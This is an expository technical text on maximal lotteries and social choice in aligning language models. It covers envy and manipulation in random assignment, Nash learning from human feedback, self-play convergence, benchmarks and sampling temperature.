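Pairwise votes limit how many people can rank each output first. Anyone who ranks an output first votes for it in every contest, so its share of first places cannot exceed its lowest vote share. Here the limits are 45% for A, 30% for B and 40% for C. Kim and colleagues work out which population shares are consistent with the votes, then choose probabilities close to them. Their method has a setting that moves it gradually towards choosing the Condorcet winner.

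A developer who wants a 51–49 split to lead to probabilities of 51% and 49% cannot, in general, guarantee this by changing the payoffs of the game behind the lottery. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth, learnable payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target distribution, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

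### Envy, lies and abstention

Even in assignment, where scarcity justifies a draw, a popular mix can leave someone envious. A mix is envy-free if no applicant prefers another's chances to their own. In 2013, Aziz and two co-authors found a problem with three applicants in which every popular mix leaves someone envious for at least one way of valuing the jobs that fits the rankings. Brandt and colleagues later found a problem with five applicants in which every popular mix leaves someone envious however they value the jobs within their ranking.

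In the second problem, three applicants rank five jobs in numerical order, Ruth ranks them 4-1-2-3-5, and Sam ranks them 1-4-2-5-3. Every popular mix divides Jobs 1, 2 and 3 equally among the first three applicants. Ruth gets Job 4 with probability at least two thirds, and Sam gets Job 5 with the same probability. Both prefer Job 4 to Job 5, so Sam would be better off with Ruth's chances. These mixes favour Ruth, who ranks Job 4 higher and Job 5 lower than Sam does.

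Becker and colleagues cite simulations in which envy under popular mixes becomes more frequent as the number of applicants grows, but they show that a lottery can avoid this envy. Their method gives all applicants the same budget of artificial money, sets a price for each job, and lets applicants buy chances. Everyone can afford everyone else's chances, so nobody is envious. The result is also Pareto-optimal if people prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better job.

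When everyone gets the same output, everyone faces the same chance of each output, so no one has reason to envy anyone else. This is true of any rule that picks one output for everyone, including one that always follows a single annotator's preferences, so it is not a reason to prefer the maximal lottery.

Lying matters in both settings. Brandt and colleagues prove that with seven or more applicants, every rule that returns popular mixes sometimes rewards a false ranking, however strongly the applicant prefers one job to another. In their example, an applicant ranks Job 6 third and Job 7 fourth. If honest, they get Job 7 with a probability of at least one half, and Job 6 otherwise. If they falsely rank Job 6 first and Job 7 last, their chance of Job 7 falls to at most two fifths, and they get Job 6 otherwise.

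Annotators can also gain from lying under the maximal lottery, though not under random ballot. Dai and Fleisig consider this less pressing in RLHF because there are so many possible responses and RLHF produces a scoring rule for all of them rather than a single winner. Neither reason applies to a lottery over a short list. Dai and Fleisig also suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems with annotators' answers.

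People may also wonder whether taking part is worthwhile. In *Random Assignment with Optional Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2017), an applicant who abstains counts as indifferent between all jobs and gets whatever the others leave. Under popular mixes, no group can be sure that abstaining will make all its members better off, but an applicant may gain nothing by taking part. Suppose two applicants rank three jobs 1-2-3 and a third ranks them 1-3-2. Every popular mix gives the third applicant Job 3, which they would also get by abstaining. If the applicants instead chose jobs in random order, the third applicant would get Job 1 a third of the time.

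Groups can do worse by taking part than by abstaining. Suppose two applicants rank four jobs 1-2-3-4, a third ranks them 2-1-3-4, and a fourth ranks Job 4 first. If everyone takes part, the third applicant gets Job 2, and the first two split the chances of Jobs 1 and 3. At least one of those two has no more than a 50% chance of getting a job from their top two. If the first three abstain, each has a two-thirds chance of getting a job from their top two. It is an open question whether a single applicant can lose by taking part, for some way of valuing the jobs.

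An annotator can also gain nothing by voting when everyone gets the same output. In the running example, adding the annotator who ranks C-B-A changes the lottery from 28.6% A, 14.3% B and 57.1% C to 27.5% A, 15.9% B and 56.5% C. If we draw once from each lottery, the new draw is better for this annotator 28.8% of the time and worse equally often.

This happens whenever the lottery can draw every output both before and after the vote is added. Each lottery then ties with every other lottery under its own set of votes. The two therefore tie with each other under both the old and new votes, so the added vote cannot favour either. An annotator who likes B almost as much as C still gains slightly, while one who cares only about getting C loses slightly. This should not deter paid annotators, but it may matter if the votes come from volunteers.

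### Disputes about facts and safety

A random draw may be acceptable for choosing between a blunt reply and a gentle one, but not between two doses of a medicine. Dai and Fleisig note that the axioms of voting theory are designed for questions without an obvious right answer. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues distinguish disagreement that reflects different values from noisy judgments of a common truth. A cycle in such noisy judgments is a sign of error.

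Suppose one answer is correct and two are wrong. Each annotator judges every pair separately, prefers the correct answer to either wrong one 60% of the time, and chooses at random between the wrong ones. With three annotators, the correct answer beats both wrong ones 42% of the time, and majorities cycle 23% of the time. With 101 annotators, these figures are about 96% and 2%. Adding annotators would therefore remove most of the cycles, whereas a lottery would sometimes resolve them by picking a wrong answer. If most annotators share a misconception, neither will help, because the wrong answer is then the Condorcet winner and the lottery always picks it.

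If each request gets its own draw, a dangerous output with a probability of only 0.1% will reach about 1,000 people in a million requests. Random ballot creates this risk if even one annotator in a thousand ranks a harmful output first. The maximal lottery excludes outputs that do badly in the vote, but annotators may like an output that harms someone else. Developers therefore need to remove unacceptable outputs before anyone votes.

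Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025) think that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer is often safer than one that mirrors the population, and refusal is sometimes necessary. They warn that too many refusals make a system less useful and that an apparently neutral answer can contain a hidden bias.

### Other responses to lasting disagreement

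Showing several answers lets users choose for themselves. A model can also combine the answers into one. If a user asks whether to confront a colleague, the model could explain when to be blunt, when to be gentle and when to wait. The combined reply is a new candidate, and if it beats each of the three separate answers, it is the Condorcet winner and no draw is needed. But it may be long and vague, and lose to all three.

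Personalisation gives different users different outputs. If it worked perfectly in the running example, everyone would get their favourite. It especially suits choices that concern only one person, such as how a model should address them. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to such choices. Under this theorem, no rule that works for every possible set of preferences can both respect unanimous preferences and give even two people the final say over one private choice each.

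The conflict arises because people may care about each other's private choices. If users care only about their own version of the output, as applicants care only about their own job, giving each user their favourite meets both conditions. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate a user's preferences from a handful of choices, and warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

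A developer who doesn't know what a particular user wants can train several reward models instead of one. Halpern and colleagues (2025) aim for the models to split the same way as the annotators on every pair of outputs. If 60% of annotators prefer X to Y, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score X higher. They train the models one at a time, each to reduce the remaining gap between the models' split and the annotators'. This requires several votes on each pair, but no information about who cast them.

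On four datasets, combinations of two to four reward models matched the splits in preferences better than any single model that assigns all the preference to one output in each pair. That is a weak baseline, because Bradley–Terry scores can also predict a 60–40 split. But strong training on those scores would still make the policy produce the majority's choice nearly every time, whereas several reward models can each train a separate policy.

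If the system picks one of these policies at random for each request, the result resembles random ballot. Minority views appear in proportion to their weight, which Halpern and colleagues consider especially valuable for creative work. Extreme views can appear too, but the researchers prove a limit on the weight of extreme reward models, which also limits how much worse the match becomes if the developer removes those models.

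The limit is not very informative when people are deeply divided. It gives at most half the weight to reward models whose rate of disagreement with annotators is more than three times the lowest possible rate, plus a small allowance. In MultiPref, one of the four datasets, the majority's average share is 63%, so even the best reward model disagrees with annotators at least 37% of the time, and no model can disagree three times as often because that would exceed 100%.

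Two sets of reward models can also match every pairwise split but differ in how often each output is chosen. The two populations in the earlier table produce identical splits, so models that rank C first could have 25% of the weight in one set and 40% in another. To tell such cases apart, Halpern and colleagues suggest asking annotators to rank several responses or pick the best of them.

When an organisation has to publish a single text, such as the rules its model should follow, none of these methods gives everyone their own version. A random draw can stop the organisers from choosing the winner themselves, but the losing side still gets no share of the result.

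## Training a language model toward the lottery

A developer can compute a maximal lottery separately for each prompt and then train the model to reproduce it. Alternatively, the model can play the margin game against copies of itself until its output distribution is the lottery. This second approach is the idea behind Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), and most experiments so far have used it.

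### Solving for a shortlist

In the direct method, the developer samples k outputs for a prompt, finds the margin for every pair, and solves the linear program. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so eight outputs need 28 comparisons and sixteen need 120. Solving the program takes almost no time, but estimating the margins takes many votes. The earlier bound on sampling error gives about 1,400 votes per pair to estimate all 28 margins to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, or about 39,000 votes for one prompt. In practice, a preference model would have to predict most of the margins.

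The system can then draw an output from the lottery and send it to the user. This needs no further training, but it means sampling eight outputs and predicting 28 margins for every request. To build the lottery into the model instead, the developer can use its probabilities p as training targets and minimise

−Σ p(y) · log π(y),

where π is the model's distribution and the sum runs over the shortlist. The minimum is at π = p. In the running example with 100 annotators, the model would train on A with weight 2/7, on B with 1/7 and on C with 4/7.

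Drawing a new reply from the lottery each time training returns to a prompt avoids teaching the model a single answer. If training instead draws once and stores the result as the correct answer, a draw of C teaches the model to give C every time, and a rival that always gives B wins 60% of the votes. The damage is smaller if the same conflict comes up in many prompts. With one draw for each of a thousand prompts, about 571 of the stored replies would be like C, and a model that generalises from them could still learn roughly the right mixture.

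Using the draws as labels for reward training is worse. Suppose each drawn output counts as preferred to the other two. Bradley–Terry scores equal to log p(y) then fit the labels exactly, and the formula for the trained policy makes π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · p(y)^β. If the reference model gives all three outputs equal probability and β is 10, the trained model outputs C 99.9% of the time.

### Playing against a copy

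Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed NLHF in 2023. It has no fixed score for each output. The policy π tries to maximise its share of votes against the opponent π′ that does best against it:

max over π, min over π′, of Σ π(y) · π′(y′) · P(y preferred to y′).

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery over all texts up to some maximum length, if a tie counts as half a win. A policy's average share of votes is then 1/2 plus half its expected margin, so the policy with the best worst-case share also has the best worst-case margin.

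Counting a tie as half a win matters even if no annotator is ever indifferent, because both players may name the same output. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y, and a player gets nothing when the outputs match. The opponent can then leave the player with nothing by naming the same output, so the player's best strategy gives X a probability of only 40%, despite its majority. If a match counts as half a win, the best strategy gives X probability one. When annotators are indifferent between two different outputs and pick at random, their recorded choices already give each output half a win on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend randomising the order of the two outputs, since people may otherwise favour the first.

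In self-play preference optimization (SPO), one model plays both sides. It generates several outputs, and each receives a reward equal to its average win rate against the others. The model then becomes more likely to produce outputs with high rewards. Because an output's reward depends on the other outputs, it changes during training. In the running example, C gets a high reward while A is common and a low one once B becomes common.

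### The three-colour experiments

In the colour experiments described earlier, Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained a policy by self-play, again without a KL penalty. This policy and the RLHF policy started from the same model and were both trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The preference function for self-play looked up vote shares in the same simulated comparisons used to train the reward model.

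| Simulated population | Maximal lottery | After RLHF | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people R-G-B, three B-R-G | B | R almost always | B almost always |
| The same five people, without G | B | B almost always | B almost always |
| Three equal groups in a cycle | One third each | G always | About 33% each |

Self-play gave the right distribution in all three cases, and removing green did not change it. But this was an easy test, with at most three one-word answers and no votes to predict.

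The cyclic case is also limited as a test. To encourage exploration, the researchers raised a bonus for varied output and made 10% of each self-play batch an even sample of the three colours. Both measures push the model towards equal probabilities, which are the correct answer here. The first two rows show that this push was not strong enough to override a majority. In an even cycle, however, the votes don't move the model once it gives each colour a probability of one third, so the test can't separate the effect of the votes from that of the exploration measures. A cycle with unequal margins, such as the running example, would be more informative.

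The training settings differed too. Self-play ran for 30 epochs with batches of 128, while RLHF ran for 4 epochs with batches of 16. This difference probably doesn't explain why RLHF chose red over blue, since the Borda result predicts that choice.

### How a KL penalty changes the mixture

Most versions of NLHF charge both players for moving away from the reference model. The objective becomes

P(π preferred to π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

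where a larger τ means a heavier charge. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, even where there are several maximal lotteries. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from 1995 for players who choose better options more often but not always. At this equilibrium,

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(P(y preferred to π)/τ).

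This is the formula for RLHF, except that an output's score is now its win rate against the trained model itself. Solving it for the running example gives these probabilities for A, B and C:

| τ | Reference model gives 33%, 33%, 33% | Reference model gives 60%, 30%, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35%, 32%, 33% | 63%, 27%, 10% |
| 0.1 | 44%, 21%, 35% | 76%, 9%, 15% |
| 0.01 | 33%, 13%, 54% | 37%, 8%, 55% |
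| 0.001 | 29%, 14%, 57% | 29%, 14%, 57% |

With τ at 0.1, A is the most likely output, although the lottery draws C twice as often as A. A heavy penalty keeps the model close to its reference, so an output's win rate against the model is almost a Borda score, and A is the Borda winner.

The penalty also pulls the mixture towards what the reference model tends to write. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on existing text resembles a random ballot among the text's writers, weighted by how much each wrote. Those writers may have little in common with the annotators.

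A rival can beat the penalised equilibrium, but the loss has a limit. The equilibrium does not lose the penalised game, so a rival ρ can win at most a share

1/2 + τ · KL(ρ ‖ π_ref)

of the votes. This is a useful limit for rivals close to the reference model. It says almost nothing about one particular long text. If a text has 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and the reference model gives each a probability of one half, the KL term is 139. Even with τ at 0.01, the limit is then above 100%.

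### Why self-play can circle

Without a penalty, a natural way to train is to make each output more or less common according to its current win rate:

new π(y) is proportional to π(y) · e^(η · P(y preferred to π)),

where η is the step size. In the running example, suppose A is too common. C beats A, so C grows. B then grows because it beats C, and A returns because it beats B. Nothing slows these movements as the mixture nears the lottery, so it overshoots.

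We can show that the mixture moves outwards. Let p be a maximal lottery that draws every output, and measure the model's distance from it by KL(p ‖ π). One step changes this distance by

log Σ π(y) · e^(η · P(y preferred to π)) − η · P(p preferred to π).

The second term is η/2, because the lottery ties with every output in its support. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is never less than the average exponent, which here is η/2 because π wins half the time against itself, so the first term is at least η/2. The distance therefore never shrinks. It grows unless every output has the same win rate, and smaller steps only slow the growth.

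The average of the policies over all of training does approach the lottery. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) object in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that using this average requires storing and running the earlier models too. A developer could use the average by choosing one stored version at random for each request. Most developers keep only the last version, which could be anywhere on the loop.

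*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) tested several training methods on a cycle of three abstract outputs. Output b beats a by 90 to 10, c beats b by 90 to 10, and a beats c by 80 to 20, so the maximal lottery is 36% a, 27% b and 36% c. Three methods that repeatedly update a model from preferences (iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO) kept cycling through the outputs and moved away from the lottery. A fourth, INPO, settled on the wrong mixture because it keeps a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference. Only the paper's own method, also called COMAL, reached the lottery.

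### Moving the reference model

COMAL and Magnetic Preference Optimization both train with a KL penalty, which makes self-play converge, then replace the reference model with the result and repeat. If a round's equilibrium is the same as its reference model, the penalty has no effect at that point. Every output the model can produce then wins exactly half the time against outputs sampled from the model, so the model is a maximal lottery over the outputs it can produce.

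Liu and colleagues prove that each round also brings the model closer to any maximal lottery p, reducing the distance KL(p ‖ π) by at least the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. In the running example, starting from equal probabilities with τ at 0.01, the first round gives 33%, 13% and 54%, and the second is within a percentage point of the lottery. With τ at 0.1, the mixture spirals inwards and takes about 25 rounds to get that close. A heavier penalty makes each round easier to solve but increases the number of rounds. In practice, nobody can tell exactly when a language model has solved a round, so Wang and colleagues move the reference after a fixed number of steps. COMAL's guarantee allows for approximate solutions.

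COMAL's theorem assumes that some maximal lottery can draw every output the initial model can produce. Liu and colleagues call this assumption mild compared with those in earlier work, but it usually fails for language models, which give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, whereas maximal lotteries usually draw only a few outputs. Without the assumption, each round still moves the model no further from the lottery, but the theorem does not guarantee that the model will converge to it.

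In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a policy plays several opponents at once, usually earlier versions of itself. If its payoff is its average win rate, the target stays the same, because a policy that is a best reply to several copies of itself is also a best reply to one. The extra opponents are meant to make training steadier. The convergence guarantee covers only the average policy, and it does not apply when different players are scored by different preference models.

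### What the benchmarks measure

The published results are mostly scores on general tests. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench use a language model to judge answers to open-ended prompts, and the Open LLM Leaderboard averages scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

| Method | Model | Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | Gemma-2B | Wins on safety questions, judged by GPT-4o | 51.8%, 69.9% and 79.5% after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Played against the starting model |
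| Magnetic | Llama-3-8B | Open LLM Leaderboard | 33.95 | Starting model: 33.16 |
| COMAL | Llama-3-8B | Share of votes, training judge | At least 60.2% | Played against each of the other methods |
| COMAL | Qwen2.5-7B | Share of votes, training judge | At least 56.9% | Played against each of the other methods |
| COMAL | Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval; Arena-Hard | 53.5; 41.3 | Best other method: 51.6; 43.8 |
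| COMAL | Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval; Arena-Hard | 42.2; 63.0 | Best other method: 42.9; 64.5 |
| Multiplayer | Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval 2; Arena-Hard; MT-Bench | 57.27; 52.26; 7.03 | INPO: 56.09; 48.03; 6.95 |

Magnetic Preference Optimization also lowered the average harm score that a separate model gave to answers on one safety dataset, from 6.37 to −11.38. Without self-play, the score fell only to −4.18. Moving the reference worked better than keeping it fixed, but a moving reference also lets the model change more from its starting point, which could explain the improvement. Liu and colleagues considered this explanation for COMAL's results and pointed out that iterative IPO, which moves its reference even more often, was less stable and did worse.

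COMAL's clearest wins came when the judge was the same one that guided its training. With GPT-4 as the judge, its lead over the best other method was small or negative. A high win rate also would not show that a model has reached the lottery. Two models that had both reached it would tie, so a 60% win rate over another method shows mainly that the other method had not. A model that has reached the lottery is guaranteed at least half the votes against any rival, including the strongest possible one. Testing this would mean training a new model specifically to beat the finished one and checking that the new model could not get much more than half the votes.

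These experiments do not show whether a language model learns the right mixture when majorities cycle. In COMAL's case the judge rules out cycles altogether. It averages the predictions of two Bradley–Terry reward models with equal weight, to imitate annotators who disagree. If r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, this judge prefers X to Y exactly when

σ(r₁(X) − r₁(Y)) + σ(r₂(X) − r₂(Y)) > 1.

Because σ(t) and σ(−t) add up to 1, the majority favours X over Y exactly when r₁(X) + r₂(X) is greater than r₁(Y) + r₂(Y), so there can be no cycle. Apart from ties, the lottery for each prompt puts all its probability on one output. With unequal weights, cycles are possible. Liu and colleagues give an example with weights of 60% and 40% in which three outputs beat one another in a cycle with 51% to 54% of the votes, but they did not train on such a judge.

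The main version of the multiplayer method takes its preferences from one reward model, which cannot produce a cycle either. Magnetic Preference Optimization uses a preference model that compares two answers directly, so its preferences could contain cycles, but Wang and colleagues did not report how often the trained model gave each kind of answer. Only the three-colour experiment and the test with three abstract outputs therefore check the mixture itself, and the second did not involve a language model.

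A proper test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could pick prompts on which a large group's majority preferences form a known cycle with unequal margins, and compute the lottery by linear programming. They could then sample several hundred replies from the trained model, sort them by answer, and compare the frequencies with the lottery's probabilities.

### A Markov chain instead of a game

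Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, replace the game with repeated revision. The model starts with an output x from the reference model and replaces it with an output y, chosen with probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · e^(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) is larger the more people prefer y to x. It then revises y in the same way, and so on. The distribution of the current output settles down to one that a further revision leaves unchanged, and this is the target. As with the follower that Pásztor and colleagues train, each new output depends on the one before, which in a simple cycle can bring users to their favourite sooner than independent draws would.

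If U is the difference between two scores, the chain, NLHF with a KL penalty and RLHF all lead to the same distribution. Koriyama and Liang prove that when U is close to this form, the chain and NLHF depart from RLHF in almost the same way. The first revision roughly reproduces RLHF with a Borda-like score, and the second adds most of the correction for cycles. In their simulation with 20 outputs, the chain and NLHF nearly coincided.

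They differ when cycles are strong relative to the penalty. To compare them on the running example, we can set U(x, y) to (P(y preferred to x) − 1/2)/τ and let the reference model give all three outputs equal probability:

| τ | NLHF: A, B, C | Markov chain: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44%, 21%, 35% | 41%, 26%, 33% |
| 0.01 | 33%, 13%, 54% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

With a weak penalty, the chain nearly always moves from A to C, from C to B and from B to A. It spends a third of its time on each, whatever the margins are.

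The chain can also fail to choose a Condorcet winner. Suppose three outputs beat one another in a cycle by 60 to 40, and a fourth, W, beats each of them by 55 to 45. From any output in the cycle, the chain usually moves to the one that beats it by 60 to 40 and seldom to W. It also rarely leaves W, but it can leave for any of the other three. With equal reference probabilities and τ at 0.01, W ends up with a probability of 25%, compared with 98% under NLHF. The maximal lottery always chooses W. Koriyama and Liang leave the chain's social choice properties to future work and have not tried the chain on a language model.

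### Sampling at low temperature

A model trained to the right mixture may still not produce it in use. Developers often lower the sampling temperature T, which raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and then rescales. For one-token answers in the running example, the effect is:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 9% | 66% |
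| 0.5 | 19% | 5% | 76% |
| Near 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0.5, a rival that always gives B wins about 54% of the votes, and near zero it wins 60%. If self-play has taught a model to name three colours with probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33%, a temperature near zero makes it name the same colour every time, which is the arbitrary result that RLHF gave.

For longer replies, a low temperature may not even favour the most likely answer, because it acts on one token at a time. Suppose all replies like A start with the same word, which has probability 29%, while replies like C start with one of three other words, each with probability 19%. A model that always takes the most likely next word will start with A's word, even though replies like C have a total probability of 57%.

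The temperature is therefore part of the policy, and the developer should choose it before training. If the model plays against itself at the temperature it will use in deployment, the win rates in training reflect the mixture of outputs users will see. Liu and colleagues, for example, sampled COMAL's training outputs at a temperature of 0.8. Running the trained model at a different temperature gives a different mixture, which may not be a maximal lottery.
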